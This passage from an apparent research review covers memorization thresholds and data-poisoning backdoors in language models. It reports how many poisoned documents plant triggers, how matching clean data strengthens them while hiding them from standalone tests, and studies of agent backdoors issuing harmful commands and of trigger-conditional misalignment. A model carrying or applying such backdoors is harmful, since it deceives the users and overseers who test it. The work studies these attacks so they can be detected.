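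They also measured how wide a network has to be to memorize its whole training set. With both axes logarithmic, the required width rose roughly in a straight line with the number of images. At a fixed batch size, the slope was about 0.4 for random labels and 0.5 to 0.7 for random pixels. A slope of 0.4 means that memorizing sixteen times as many images takes a network about three times as wide. Since the number of parameters grows roughly with the square of the width, a constant capacity per parameter would give a slope of 0.5. These results are therefore broadly consistent with the earlier estimates of storage in bits per parameter.

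The network needed fewer exposures to memorize each random label when the dataset contained more of them. At fixed batch size, the number of exposures needed for 95% accuracy closely followed a + b/n, where n is the number of images. For random labels, this fit gives about 59 exposures with 3,125 images and 36 with 50,000. In this setting, other data seems to have helped memorization more than it interfered. This may be because the network needs a certain number of updates before it can memorize efficiently, and each pass through a larger dataset contains more updates. But the number of exposures also fell when Attri and Guth increased the batch size and step size along with the dataset, which kept the number of updates per pass about the same. They trained each combination of width and dataset size only once, so the experiments don't show how much these results vary between seeds.

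### Clusters near a threshold

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that, near a threshold, scores from repeated runs can form two separate clusters with few runs in between. If random variation only added a little noise, the scores would be spread around an average instead.

Researchers trained small models to add numbers, using 200 random seeds at each model size, and tested them on numbers longer than any in the training data. The smallest models all failed. Just above a minimum size, some runs generalized well and others hardly at all. As size increased further, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common score jumped from low to high. A developer who trained one model per size could therefore see either a smooth improvement or a sudden breakthrough, depending on the seeds.

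Training large models hundreds of times would have been too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues replaced the final attention layer and output layer of two existing language models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, with random values. They then continued training the models on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, using 80 seeds for each mixture. When the questions made up 5% of the data, most runs of the smaller model scored near zero because they did not answer in the required format. At 10%, its runs split between scores near zero and scores of at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 runs reached about 25% or more. The larger model reached that level consistently at 10%.

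The models' loss on the questions also formed clusters, which a statistical test confirmed for the 10% mixture, so the clusters are not simply a result of marking answers right or wrong. Ordinary training loss had a single smooth peak across runs, so it would probably give a developer little indication of which cluster a run belonged to.

In another experiment, models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fit both the correct grammatical rule and a shortcut based on word order. With 80 seeds, most six-layer models applied the correct rule to new sentences every time, while some always used the shortcut. Three-layer models mostly scored around 70% and did not follow either rule consistently. So larger models can differ more between runs even though each one behaves more consistently.

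In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), Baherwani, Chen and colleagues found similar variation in the PolyPythias models, which were trained from scratch. Some of the smaller models never learned to continue a repeated sequence of numbers, while all ten runs did at 160 million and at 410 million parameters. The point in training when the ability appeared also varied between runs. It usually appeared abruptly, when several attention heads (the parts of a model that carry information between tokens) learned which tokens to attend to. Copying these attention patterns into the last version of the model saved before the change recovered most of the improvement.

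None of these skills is as rare as a string that appears a few dozen times. The MMLU questions, for example, made up at least 5% of the data. It's also unclear whether collections of facts behave this way. At one point near their threshold, Gu and colleagues reported an average accuracy of 7.3% over three seeds. The three runs could have been similar, or one could have learned about a fifth of the facts while the other two learned none.

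### Forecasting a probability

Near a threshold, a forecast of the average outcome can be misleading. If 3 in 10 runs learn a behavior completely and the rest don't learn it at all, the average score is 30%, but every run scores either 0% or 100%. The best yes-or-no forecast is that a run will not learn the behavior, and it will be wrong for 30% of runs. It is more useful to forecast the probability that a run learns the behavior and describe what a successful run would look like. Far from the threshold, this probability is close to 0 or 1, and the seed matters much less.

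Trial runs give only a rough estimate of such a probability. If none of a developer's trial runs shows a behavior, the highest probability that is still compatible with that result, at the usual 95% confidence level, is:

| Trial runs without the behavior | Highest compatible probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 80 | 3.7% |

A single clean run therefore provides very little information about a setting near a threshold. These figures also apply only if the trial runs use the same model size and data as the final run. With smaller trial models, the developer would have to estimate how the probability changes with size.

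The same problem limits forecasts of which individual strings a model will memorize. Suppose two runs with the same data, model size and training method each memorize 40 passages, and 24 of those passages are the same. Using the first run to predict the second would give a precision and recall of 60%. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* that subtle differences between runs may also change whether their method recognizes a particular text as training data.

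There is very little data on this for large models. Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million parameters because of the cost. Most of the earlier sets of repeated runs they list used small models. The largest is a set of ten 7-billion-parameter runs with the Llama 2 design, whose checkpoints are not public. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting training data in models with up to 32 billion parameters, notes that none of the papers it compares reports results for more than one seed, and it also uses only one because of the cost of repeated runs. Most thresholds measured in large models therefore come from one run per setting and could shift in a repeat experiment.

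## What besides frequency makes a rare pattern learnable?

The memorization rankings for movie-review sentences barely changed with the random seed, so chance can't account for every difference between equally common patterns. Much depends on how well the model can already predict the pattern, and on what it can learn about the pattern from the rest of the training data.

### The same exposures, different results

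Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, compared texts that appeared equally often but differed in how predictable they were. They continued training two copies of a partly trained Pythia model on the same data, but added new passages to the data for one copy. The new passages were 100 excerpts of 256 tokens from web pages newer than the model's training data, and the same excerpts with their tokens shuffled. They scored each passage by prompting the model with many pieces of it and recording the longest continuation that matched the passage exactly.

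The models learned very little from a single exposure. With batches of 128 examples, the 6.9-billion-parameter model reproduced at most about 12 tokens of an ordinary passage and 5 of a shuffled one. Larger batches gave shorter matches for ordinary passages, and Pythia's original batches held 1,024 examples. The matches may include some lucky guesses, because the score takes the best result from many prompts.

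Huang, Yang and Potts then repeated the passages once in every 50,000 examples. Models saved later in training memorized longer stretches than those saved earlier, and a model with 2.8 billion parameters memorized more after 20 exposures than one with 160 million did after 40. All but one of the saved models memorized more of the ordinary passages than of the shuffled ones, although the unusual token combinations in a shuffled passage could serve as a unique cue and so might have made it easier to memorize.

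The result makes sense in terms of capacity. Suppose a model needs an average of 3.5 bits to encode each token of an ordinary passage and 11 bits for each token of a shuffled one. Storing 50 tokens exactly then takes about 175 bits for the ordinary passage and 550 for the shuffled one. A better model needs fewer bits for the ordinary passage, so it has less to store.

Measurements inside the models support this account. The copy that had never seen the passages correctly predicted about a quarter of the tokens in the memorized stretches. For the other tokens, Huang, Yang and Potts transferred internal values from the trained copy to the untrained one, which could make the untrained copy produce the next memorized token. In most layers, more than half of the successful transfers still worked when the untrained copy used its own weights for that layer's computation. No transfer at a single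 location made the untrained copy produce more than the first few tokens. The model seems to store information about some of the tokens and fill in the rest with its general knowledge of language. These tests used the 160-million-parameter model, and the study covers only Pythia.

### Strings that only look rare

The 6.9-billion-parameter model also seemed to have memorized some very rare sequences from its original training. About 6% of its memorized sequences appeared less than once in 5 million examples. When Huang, Yang and Potts read these, they found four kinds of text:

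| Kind of text | Share |
|---|---|
| A template whose variable parts are already in the prompt | 54% |
| A variant of another text, with different spacing, punctuation or wording | 21% |
| A regular pattern, such as numbers in order or a repeated phrase | 17% |
| A combination of common patterns that follows a rule given in the prompt | 8% |

In each case, either the count had missed near-copies or the model could already produce the text before it had seen it.

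*Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) sorts the sequences that Pythia models memorized into three groups. *Recited* sequences have at least six exact copies in the training data. *Reconstructed* sequences repeat a phrase or continue a regular series of numbers, so a model can complete them without storing them. *Recollected* sequences are the rest, which the models reproduced although they were neither common nor regular.

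Most memorized sequences were recited at every model size, but the share that were recollected rose from 4.5% in the model with 70 million parameters to 11.3% in the model with 12 billion. Sequences with more copies were more likely to be memorized, up to five copies, after which the number of copies made little difference. This is a correlation in ordinary data, where heavily copied texts are mostly software licenses, liturgy and website boilerplate, so it doesn't show that a sixth copy of a particular text has no effect.

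Among rare sequences, the ones the models memorized were less likely than the others to contain rare tokens. Their continuations were usually easy to predict, but their openings tended to be surprising. Prashanth and colleagues suggest that an unusual opening works like an index entry because it leads to only one continuation.

Many recollected texts were legal or liturgical, and such texts exist in many slightly different versions. The exact count for each version is low even if the model has seen nearly the same words hundreds of times. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) measured how much such near-copies contribute to memorization. It scored how accurately a test could detect whether an artificial passage had been in the training data, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect result. The score was 0.59 with one copy and 0.90 with ten exact copies. It was still 0.87 when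 the copies differed from the original in four tokens, and 0.68 when about a third of the tokens were changed.

Removing exact copies of a text therefore doesn't reliably prevent a model from producing it. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), as in the experiment with 151,598 removed sequences, a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model could still complete a significant fraction of 1,000 strings that had been removed from its training data. To count exposures, a developer has to decide how much overlap makes something a copy. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* makes this choice explicit by requiring a match of n tokens in a row, where n is adjustable.

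### How many copies a string needs

Near-copies may not fully explain why some strings need fewer exposures. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) examined how other training data affects recited and recollected sequences in Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. At many points in training, they simulated one update and compared its direction with the direction that would lower the loss on each sequence.

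In the 1-billion-parameter model, updates from other data worked against the recited sequences almost from the beginning, but their average effect on recollected sequences was close to zero. Eichin and colleagues conclude that a recited sequence needs many copies to repair the damage training keeps doing to what the model has stored of it, while a recollected sequence needs few because it is damaged little.

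However, the groups were defined by their outcomes. A string that stays memorized after a few exposures must have avoided serious interference, so the result doesn't help a developer predict which strings will avoid it. Low interference is also not enough for memorization, because the other data had almost no average effect on the strings that the model failed to memorize either. Exposures to memorized strings pointed more closely toward a lower loss on those strings than exposures to the other strings did. The average similarity was 0.3 to 0.4 for recited strings, about 0.25 for recollected ones and 0.18 for those not memorized. Each group contained only 32 sequences, and the simulated updates left out the optimizer's momentum.

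### Typical examples first

If predictable patterns are easier to store, a model should memorize typical examples before unusual ones, even when each appears only once. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues, 2026) found this in diffusion models, which generate images or strings by starting from noise and removing it step by step.

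The models trained on 20,000 distinct artificial strings. Rules built each string by replacing one symbol with two, then each of those with two, until there were 16. At one of these steps, some rules were used more often than others, so a string could be typical or unusual even though it appeared only once. The rules allowed about 6.4 billion strings, so a model that had learned only the rules would rarely produce a training string by chance.

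For each training string, Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues recorded when in training it first appeared among 100,000 outputs. On average, the model reproduced strings earlier if they were more probable under the rules. It copied common fragments before any whole strings, and for a time it produced the most common fragments too often. Models trained on data with more unusual strings took longer to memorize it. A model trained on 10,000 celebrity photographs also tended to reproduce more typical faces earlier. The researchers estimated how typical each face was from 40 labeled attributes, such as baldness.

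The evidence for text is mixed. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) reports that the examples language models memorized most consistently were more predictable and easier to compress than others. But Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues cite several studies, including that of Morris and colleagues, in which unusual texts were overrepresented among the memorized ones. They also leave open whether their own result applies to models that predict the next token.

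Different definitions of memorization may explain part of the disagreement. Morris and colleagues counted only what a good reference model could not predict, which is little of a typical text, while a test of exact reproduction counts the whole text. The two kinds of study can therefore rank the same examples in opposite orders.

A threshold such as "20 copies are enough" can at best hold for one kind of text in one model. A model needs fewer copies to learn a slightly altered software license, most of which it has already learned, than to learn an equally long string of random characters. Complexity plays a similar role in the utility ranking, but here a pattern's complexity depends on what the model has already learned.

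### A backdoor that needs clean data

The surrounding data can also determine whether a model learns a pattern at all. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) took Qwen3-8B, a finished language model with 8 billion parameters, and trained it further (fine-tuned it) on a smaller dataset of number lists. Another copy of the model had written these lists for a user called Michael while instructed to answer everything in German. A model can pick up a trait from another model's unrelated output, such as these numbers, if both started from the same parameters. This is called subliminal learning.

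After training on 5,000 of these lists, the model never answered in German. Clarke and colleagues then added 100,000 clean lists, which the original model had written for users with other names or no name, without the German instruction. With the same poisoned examples, the model now answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

The larger dataset also meant more training steps, but the extra steps don't explain the result. When the model trained on the 5,000 poisoned lists for as many steps as the largest mixture took, it still never answered in German. With 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones, it answered in German at most 4% of the time.

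Three other experiments gave similar results. The table compares their attack success rates with those of the German experiment:

| Planted behavior | Poisoned examples alone | Success rate | Poisoned + clean | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering in German | 5,000 | 0% | 5,000 + 100,000 | 72.0% |
| Answering as if in the 19th century | 600 | 8.1% | 600 + 20,000 | 71.9% |
| Misaligned answers | 970 | 6.7% | 194 + 776 | 15.7% |
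| Reading a digit as 7 | 500 | 9.8% | 500 + 9,000 | 60.5% |

In the 19th-century experiment, the poisoned examples answered Michael's requests for a bird species with obsolete names, while the clean examples gave other users current names. Another language model judged whether the answers to general questions sounded as if they came from the 19th century. A human reviewer checked 220 answers that this judge had counted and found a coherent 19th-century persona in only 55.5% of them. The true rates are therefore probably lower, but the same judge scored the models trained with and without clean data.

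In the misalignment experiment, the answers in the poisoned examples exploited a task's stated scoring rule instead of doing the task well. These examples included an inoculation prompt, which is an instruction that asks for the bad behavior. Developers use such prompts so that a model will associate the behavior with the instruction and avoid it otherwise. The clean examples were normal answers under a normal instruction. The untrained model already gave misaligned answers to 4.3% of unrelated questions under the inoculation prompt, so training on the poisoned examples alone had little effect. Training on the mixture of poisoned and clean examples more than doubled the rate reached with poisoned examples alone, while the rate under the normal instruction stayed at about 4.5%.

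The last experiment used a small image classifier, so the effect isn't limited to language models or to subliminal learning. The poisoned images were digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner, labeled as 7. The experiment tested whether the patch would also make the model classify a 5, 6, 8 or 9 as a 7. Adding clean images of the digits 0 to 4 raised the success rate to 60.5%, but adding the same number of correctly labeled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 lowered it to 6.2%.

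### Which feature marks the behavior?

In the poisoned number lists, two features always appear together: the task of continuing a list and the name Michael. The model has no way to tell which of them goes with German. Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple linear model that divides the trait between the task and the trigger. If the full trait has size 1, and t and g are the parts that the model attributes to the task and the trigger, fitting the data amounts to minimizing:

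n_p × (1 − t − g)² + (a + q × n_c) × t² + c × g²

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean examples match the poisoned ones, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same task. The constants a and c are penalties that keep the model close to its original state. The penalty on the task, a, is much smaller, because a network represents the kind of request it is answering far more strongly than it represents a name. Each clean example shows the task without the trait, which makes it more costly to attribute the trait to the task. The best value of g is:

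g = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

With the values that Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration, a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with closely matching clean data (q = 1), the formula gives:

| Poisoned | Clean | Attributed to the trigger | Attributed to the task | Not learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 3% | 96% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0 | 3% | 97% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 37% | 52% | 11% |
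| 5,000 | 100,000 | 76% | 1% | 23% |
| 500 | 100,000 | 25% | 0% | 75% |

An ordinary conversation contains the name but not the task, so only the part the model attributed to the trigger affects its answers. A model trained only on the poisoned examples learns the trait but links it to number lists. The table also shows why adding more poisoned examples doesn't help without clean ones, and why very few poisoned examples fail even with plenty of clean data.

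For a dataset of fixed size, the formula predicts that a mixture of clean and poisoned data works best. This held in the German experiment with 30,000 examples, where the success rate was 0% with only clean or only poisoned data and peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the data was poisoned. In a second set of runs, the success rate peaked at a lower value, when 35% of the data was poisoned. If the clean examples matched perfectly, the formula would put the peak at 50% poisoned data. A peak at 30% to 35% corresponds to a q of about 0.2 to 0.3.

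Three further results support the explanation. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from all examples, the German answers disappeared in all nine settings they tried. The rate was also 0% when they replaced all the clean lists with general instructions and answers. They also measured how far training moved the model's internal state in the direction that an instruction to speak German would move it. Training on 100,000 poisoned lists moved it slightly for every name, too little to change the answers. Training on the mixture moved it about six times as far for Michael and barely at all for other names.

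The formula predicts that poisoned examples alone will never be enough, but Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller model, began to learn the German backdoor from about 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean ones, and its success rate reached 100% with 200,000. The formula also leaves out the choice of optimizer, which matters. Gemma-3-4b-it never learned to answer in German when it was trained with plain gradient descent instead of AdamW.

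### When dilution still weakens learning

The Hubble models memorized inserted texts less well when the corpus was longer, which seems to contradict these results. Two separate effects of adding data can explain the difference. More data makes exposures to the pattern rarer within training, which leaves more time for interference, and it may also provide a contrast that shows what the pattern depends on. The Hubble passages were strings to be stored, with no hidden trigger to identify, so more web text could only dilute them. The matching clean data in the German experiment had both effects, and the contrast mattered more.

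Clarke and colleagues also found ordinary dilution. With 10,000 poisoned and 20,000 clean lists, the success rate was 33.6%. When general instruction data replaced half of the clean lists, the rate fell to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who had written the answers. Too much matching data can also lower the success rate when there are few poisoned examples. With 500 poisoned and 25,000 clean lists, the highest rates in two runs were 10% and 24%. With 200,000 clean lists, they were 0% and 2%, and only about one batch in three contained a poisoned list.

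With 1,500 poisoned lists, however, the highest rate in each run stayed between 42% and 62% at every amount of clean data tested, up to 400,000 lists. With 400,000 clean lists, batches contained an average of only 0.5 poisoned lists, so the model doesn't need one in every batch to learn the pattern.

The model also does not need to see any list twice. One pass over 50,000 different poisoned lists and a million clean ones gave a success rate of 84%, compared with 72% for ten passes over a tenth as much data. The link between the name and the trait has to recur, whereas memorizing a string requires repetition of the string itself or something close to it.

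It is unclear how common the effect is outside these experiments. Apart from the image classifier, Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned two small models, almost always by training a small set of added parameters, and did not test pretraining. They found no such effect in one of their datasets, which contained risky financial advice, because the poisoned examples alone made the model misaligned.

Clean data can still change when such a model misbehaves. Training OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code alone makes it give misaligned answers to unrelated questions. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) mixed the insecure code with ordinary conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture, less than 0.4% of the model's answers to standard test questions were misaligned. But when the prompt asked for the answer as Python code, the rate was 22.3% with only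 20% insecure code. A developer who added clean data and ran only the standard test would conclude that the problem was gone.

### A cue that never appeared in training

In all of these cases, the training data contained the trigger or something like it. Betley, Cocola and colleagues showed in *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors* that a model can also respond to a trigger that its fine-tuning data did not contain. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, on the benevolent goals of the robot hero in the later *Terminator* films. In the first film, set in 1984, the same actor plays a robot sent to kill. When told in a prompt that the year was 1984, the fine-tuned model sometimes adopted the killer's goals, although neither that year nor those goals appeared in the fine-tuning data.

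Betley and colleagues call this an inductive backdoor because the model infers both the trigger and the behavior. A reader pointed out that the fine-tuning goals were specific enough for anyone who knows the films to recognize. Betley and colleagues agreed that this makes the result easier to understand, but noted that another inference was just as reasonable, because in a later film, also reflected in the fine-tuning data, the friendly robot protects the heroine in 1984.

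Another of their experiments used strings of digits as triggers, in which a number in a fixed position determined which US president the model should imitate. In some runs, the model learned to respond correctly to strings for presidents left out of the training data, and its accuracy on them jumped from chance to perfect during the second pass through the data. In the other runs, accuracy on these strings stayed at chance. The training loss fell smoothly and looked similar in both groups, so it didn't show which runs would succeed.

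The model can also generalize from examples that seem harmless. In the bird-name experiment that Clarke and colleagues later adapted, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 outdated bird names, after which it gave the number of U.S. states as 38. They also used 90 facts that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner's music. None of the facts was harmful or identified him on its own, but together they led the model to adopt his persona. When they gave these examples a distinctive format and mixed them with ordinary examples that made up 97% of the data, the persona appeared only in response to that format.

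Betley and colleagues' explanation is that the training examples are much more probable if the speaker lives in the 19th century, and that the model's earlier training included text from many such speakers. A person who speaks normally except when naming birds would fit the examples equally well, but the earlier training probably included no one like that. Betley and colleagues proposed this explanation after they had the results, and they offer no general theory that would predict what a model will learn from a new dataset.

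A developer who inspects examples one at a time would have no reason to remove a list of numbers, an old bird name or a fondness for Wagner. A developer who tested a suspicious set by training on it alone would also have missed the German backdoor, because the result was 0%. To find it, the developer would have to mix the set with clean examples of the same task, then test the model on prompts that contain the suspicious examples' distinguishing features. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing such features before combining data from different sources, but have not tested this. Neither measure would have revealed the effect of the year 1984, because that year was not in the data.

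## Does a poisoning trigger need a fixed number of examples or a fixed share of the data?

Training on more data makes a backdoor harder to plant if it needs a fixed share of the data, because the attacker has to supply more poisoned documents, but offers no protection if the backdoor needs a fixed number of them. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, poisoning 0.1% of the main training data would take about 5.9 billion tokens, while the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues planted contained about 420,000.

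Early work on poisoning pretraining data measured the poison as a share of the data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then trained each model further on clean data to turn it into a chatbot. Three of the four planted behaviors measurably survived: producing gibberish, repeating the prompt, and favoring one product or false claim over another. The fourth, complying with harmful requests, did not. Gibberish survived even at a share of 0.001%, or a million tokens. Larger models were more prone to repeating their prompts, but size had no clear effect on the other behaviors. Since every model trained on the same amount of text, a fixed share was also a fixed number, so we can't tell from these comparisons between sizes whether the share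 or the number matters.

### The same number at every size

Souly and colleagues separated the effect of number from the effect of share by keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while the clean data grew. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using compute efficiently. The largest model therefore saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on double as many tokens. For each of these eight settings, they trained models with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds for each number, for a total of 72 models.

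The planted behavior was writing gibberish after the trigger, and the measure of success was how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the generated text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model would be choosing between at each step, and an increase of 50 already indicated visibly degraded text. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed.

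The runs with half and double the usual data allow a more direct test because they hold model size constant. For the 600-million-parameter model, the smallest dataset has 6 billion tokens and the largest has 24 billion. At 1,680 tokens per document, 100 poisoned documents make up 0.0028% of the smallest dataset, and they failed to implant the backdoor. In the largest dataset, 250 documents succeeded even though they make up only 0.0018%. The same is true of the 2-billion-parameter model. At least for this behavior, there can't be a fixed share above which the backdoor appears.

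The "nearly constant" minimum could still be 110 documents for one model size and 240 for another, and the results would look the same. But the curves for different sizes overlapped throughout training with 500 documents, so the real difference is probably smaller. A fixed share would have required about 22 times as many documents for the largest model as for the smallest.

Souly and colleagues tested simple behaviors. The trigger made models produce gibberish or, in a second set of pretraining experiments, switch to German. They chose these behaviors partly because they could measure both without further training, and they leave open whether a more complex behavior needs more examples. The language-switching backdoor slowly weakened when pretraining continued on clean data. Training designed to counter the backdoor, using English answers to German questions, brought its success rate close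 to zero in a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model.

### Number and ratio in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is much cheaper than pretraining, so Souly and colleagues could vary the clean data more widely there. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples so that it would comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. The success rate approximately followed this formula, where n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples:

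success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

According to the formula, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. If the trigger needed a fixed share of the data, the larger dataset would take 3,000. Souly and colleagues caution that many other formulas would fit the same range of data, so this one is better read as a sign that the number needed depends only weakly on dataset size than as a law.

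They got a similar result with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and the language-switching behavior. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. But the number needed depended strongly on the step size. With the 1,000-example dataset, it rose from 20 to 90 when they reduced the step size by a factor of 16.

In the Llama experiment, for every poisoned example the dataset also contained a harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal, so the ratio of poisoned examples to the clean examples most like them was always one to one. Only the number of harmless instructions varied independently. In Clarke and colleagues' experiments, only closely matching clean data strengthened the trigger, which may be why a hundredfold increase in harmless instructions had so little effect in the Llama experiment.

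*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of poisoned examples separately from the number of matching clean ones. Its 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model used 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones, and counted a backdoor as learned if it succeeded at least 90% of the time. No run learned the backdoor with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up 49% of the data. Success became common at about 1,000 poisoned examples but showed no steady trend with their share of the data.

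The ratio of poisoned to clean examples did affect whether the behavior stayed tied to the trigger. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of the 36 models that had learned the backdoor showed the behavior on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger. When poisoned examples were the majority, only 7 of 27 models were that selective. A developer could notice the less selective models in ordinary testing. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on the seed. In one setting, four runs with almost identical training losses had success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%.

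So even where a fixed number describes the results well, it is specific to the behavior, model and training method. A few dozen examples were enough for Llama, 250 documents were enough to teach a model to produce gibberish during pretraining, and about 1,000 examples were enough for the behavior in Pallakonda and colleagues' experiments.

### Success that grows with model size

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more demanding behavior. Their models were agents, meaning that a computer executes the commands they write, and the planted behavior was issuing a particular harmful command. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% (100 million tokens, or about 500,000 short documents) were poisoned. They then trained each model on clean data in three stages: imitating example answers,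 learning to prefer better answers to worse ones, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

They used two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string that does not occur in normal text, and the other was a type of ordinary string that can appear in normal requests. For each prompt they sampled 32 attempts and, in their main measure, counted a success if any of them contained the command. The table gives the averages of three runs after all the clean training, with the lowest and highest run in parentheses:

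| Trigger | Parameters | Any of 32 attempts | Single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary string | 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 0.7% (0.0–1.7) |
| Ordinary string | 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 10.9% (1.5–25.7) |
| Ordinary string | 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 50.9% (37.2–61.8) |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) | 0.1% (0.0–0.2) |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 0.4% (0.0–1.1) |
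| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) | 1.8% (0.2–4.0) |

Average success rose with size on both measures, but results varied widely between runs. With the rare string, the best run at 0.6 billion parameters did almost as well as the worst run at 4 billion. The two measures also describe different risks. In the best 4-billion run with the rare string, 4.0% of single attempts succeeded, and 20% of prompts had at least one success in 32 attempts. If all prompts had been equally vulnerable, nearly three quarters would have had at least one. The successes were concentrated in a minority of prompts, so a small set of test prompts could easily miss them.

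Clean training did not remove the backdoor. With the ordinary string, the 4-billion-parameter model's rate of at least one success in 32 attempts was 30.2% after pretraining, 92.0% after the first clean stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. Hu and colleagues attribute the initial rise to format, because a model fresh from pretraining has not yet learned to respond as an agent. The three runs ranged from 1.3% to 85.0% before the first clean stage, but all ended above 87%. A test right after pretraining would have made at least one of them look safe when it was not.

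Unpoisoned models never issued the command. In the poisoned models, it appeared in at most 0.06% of attempts on matching tasks without the trigger.

These rates come from the more effective of two sets of poisoned documents. With the other set, at the same 0.1% share, the 4-billion-parameter model's rate was only 3.2% with the ordinary string and 0.0% with the rare one.

Hu and colleagues also tried less poison, with one run per setting. All but the first three rows below use smaller datasets, matched to the size of the model. The trigger is the rare string, and the rates are for any of 32 attempts after all clean training:

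| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned documents | Share | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 100 billion | about 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 2,500 | 0.003% | 0.1% |

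All five runs tried with 250 documents, which covered both triggers and all three model sizes, had a success rate of 0%. This does not contradict Souly and colleagues' result, because these documents were much shorter, and 250 of them contained only about 50,000 tokens, roughly an eighth as many as in Souly and colleagues' 250. The behavior was also harder, and the models had gone through clean training designed to make them useful agents.

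### What each study held fixed

The two studies changed different things, which may be why their results seem to conflict on whether model size matters. Souly and colleagues increased model size and clean data together. In their main experiment, Hu and colleagues increased only model size and kept both the number and the share of poisoned tokens the same, so that experiment can't show whether the number or the share matters.

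A third design keeps the poisoned share of the data fixed, so the number of poisoned examples grows with the dataset. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter. The poison was meant to make the models prefer one company over a competitor, without any trigger. Before fine-tuning, this preference was roughly equally strong at every model size, especially at higher poison shares, although the largest model had seen 20 times as many poisoned tokens as the smallest. After fine-tuning on clean data, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while the 709-million-parameter model kept less than 15%.

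| Study | Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned tokens | Share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, 250 documents | 600 million to 13 billion | 12 to 260 billion | 420,000 | 0.0035% to 0.00016% | Similar success at every size |
| Hu and colleagues, main runs | 0.6 to 4 billion | 100 billion | 100 million | 0.1% | Success rises with size |
| Zhang and colleagues, main runs | 604 million to 7 billion | 100 billion | 100 million | 0.1% | Mostly no clear effect of size |
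| Graf and colleagues, highest share | 65 million to 1.3 billion | 2.6 to 52 billion | 2.6 to 52 million | 0.1% | Similar effect at first; larger models keep less |
| Wei and colleagues (Hubble) | 1 or 8 billion | 100 or 500 billion | Same number of copies | Five times lower in the longer corpus | Weaker memorization in the longer corpus |

One way to fit these findings together is to suppose that larger models learn from fewer exposures, while more clean data works against them. Souly and colleagues suggest something like this themselves. As a rough formula, with N parameters and D training tokens, the number of exposures needed would be proportional to:

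D^a / N^b

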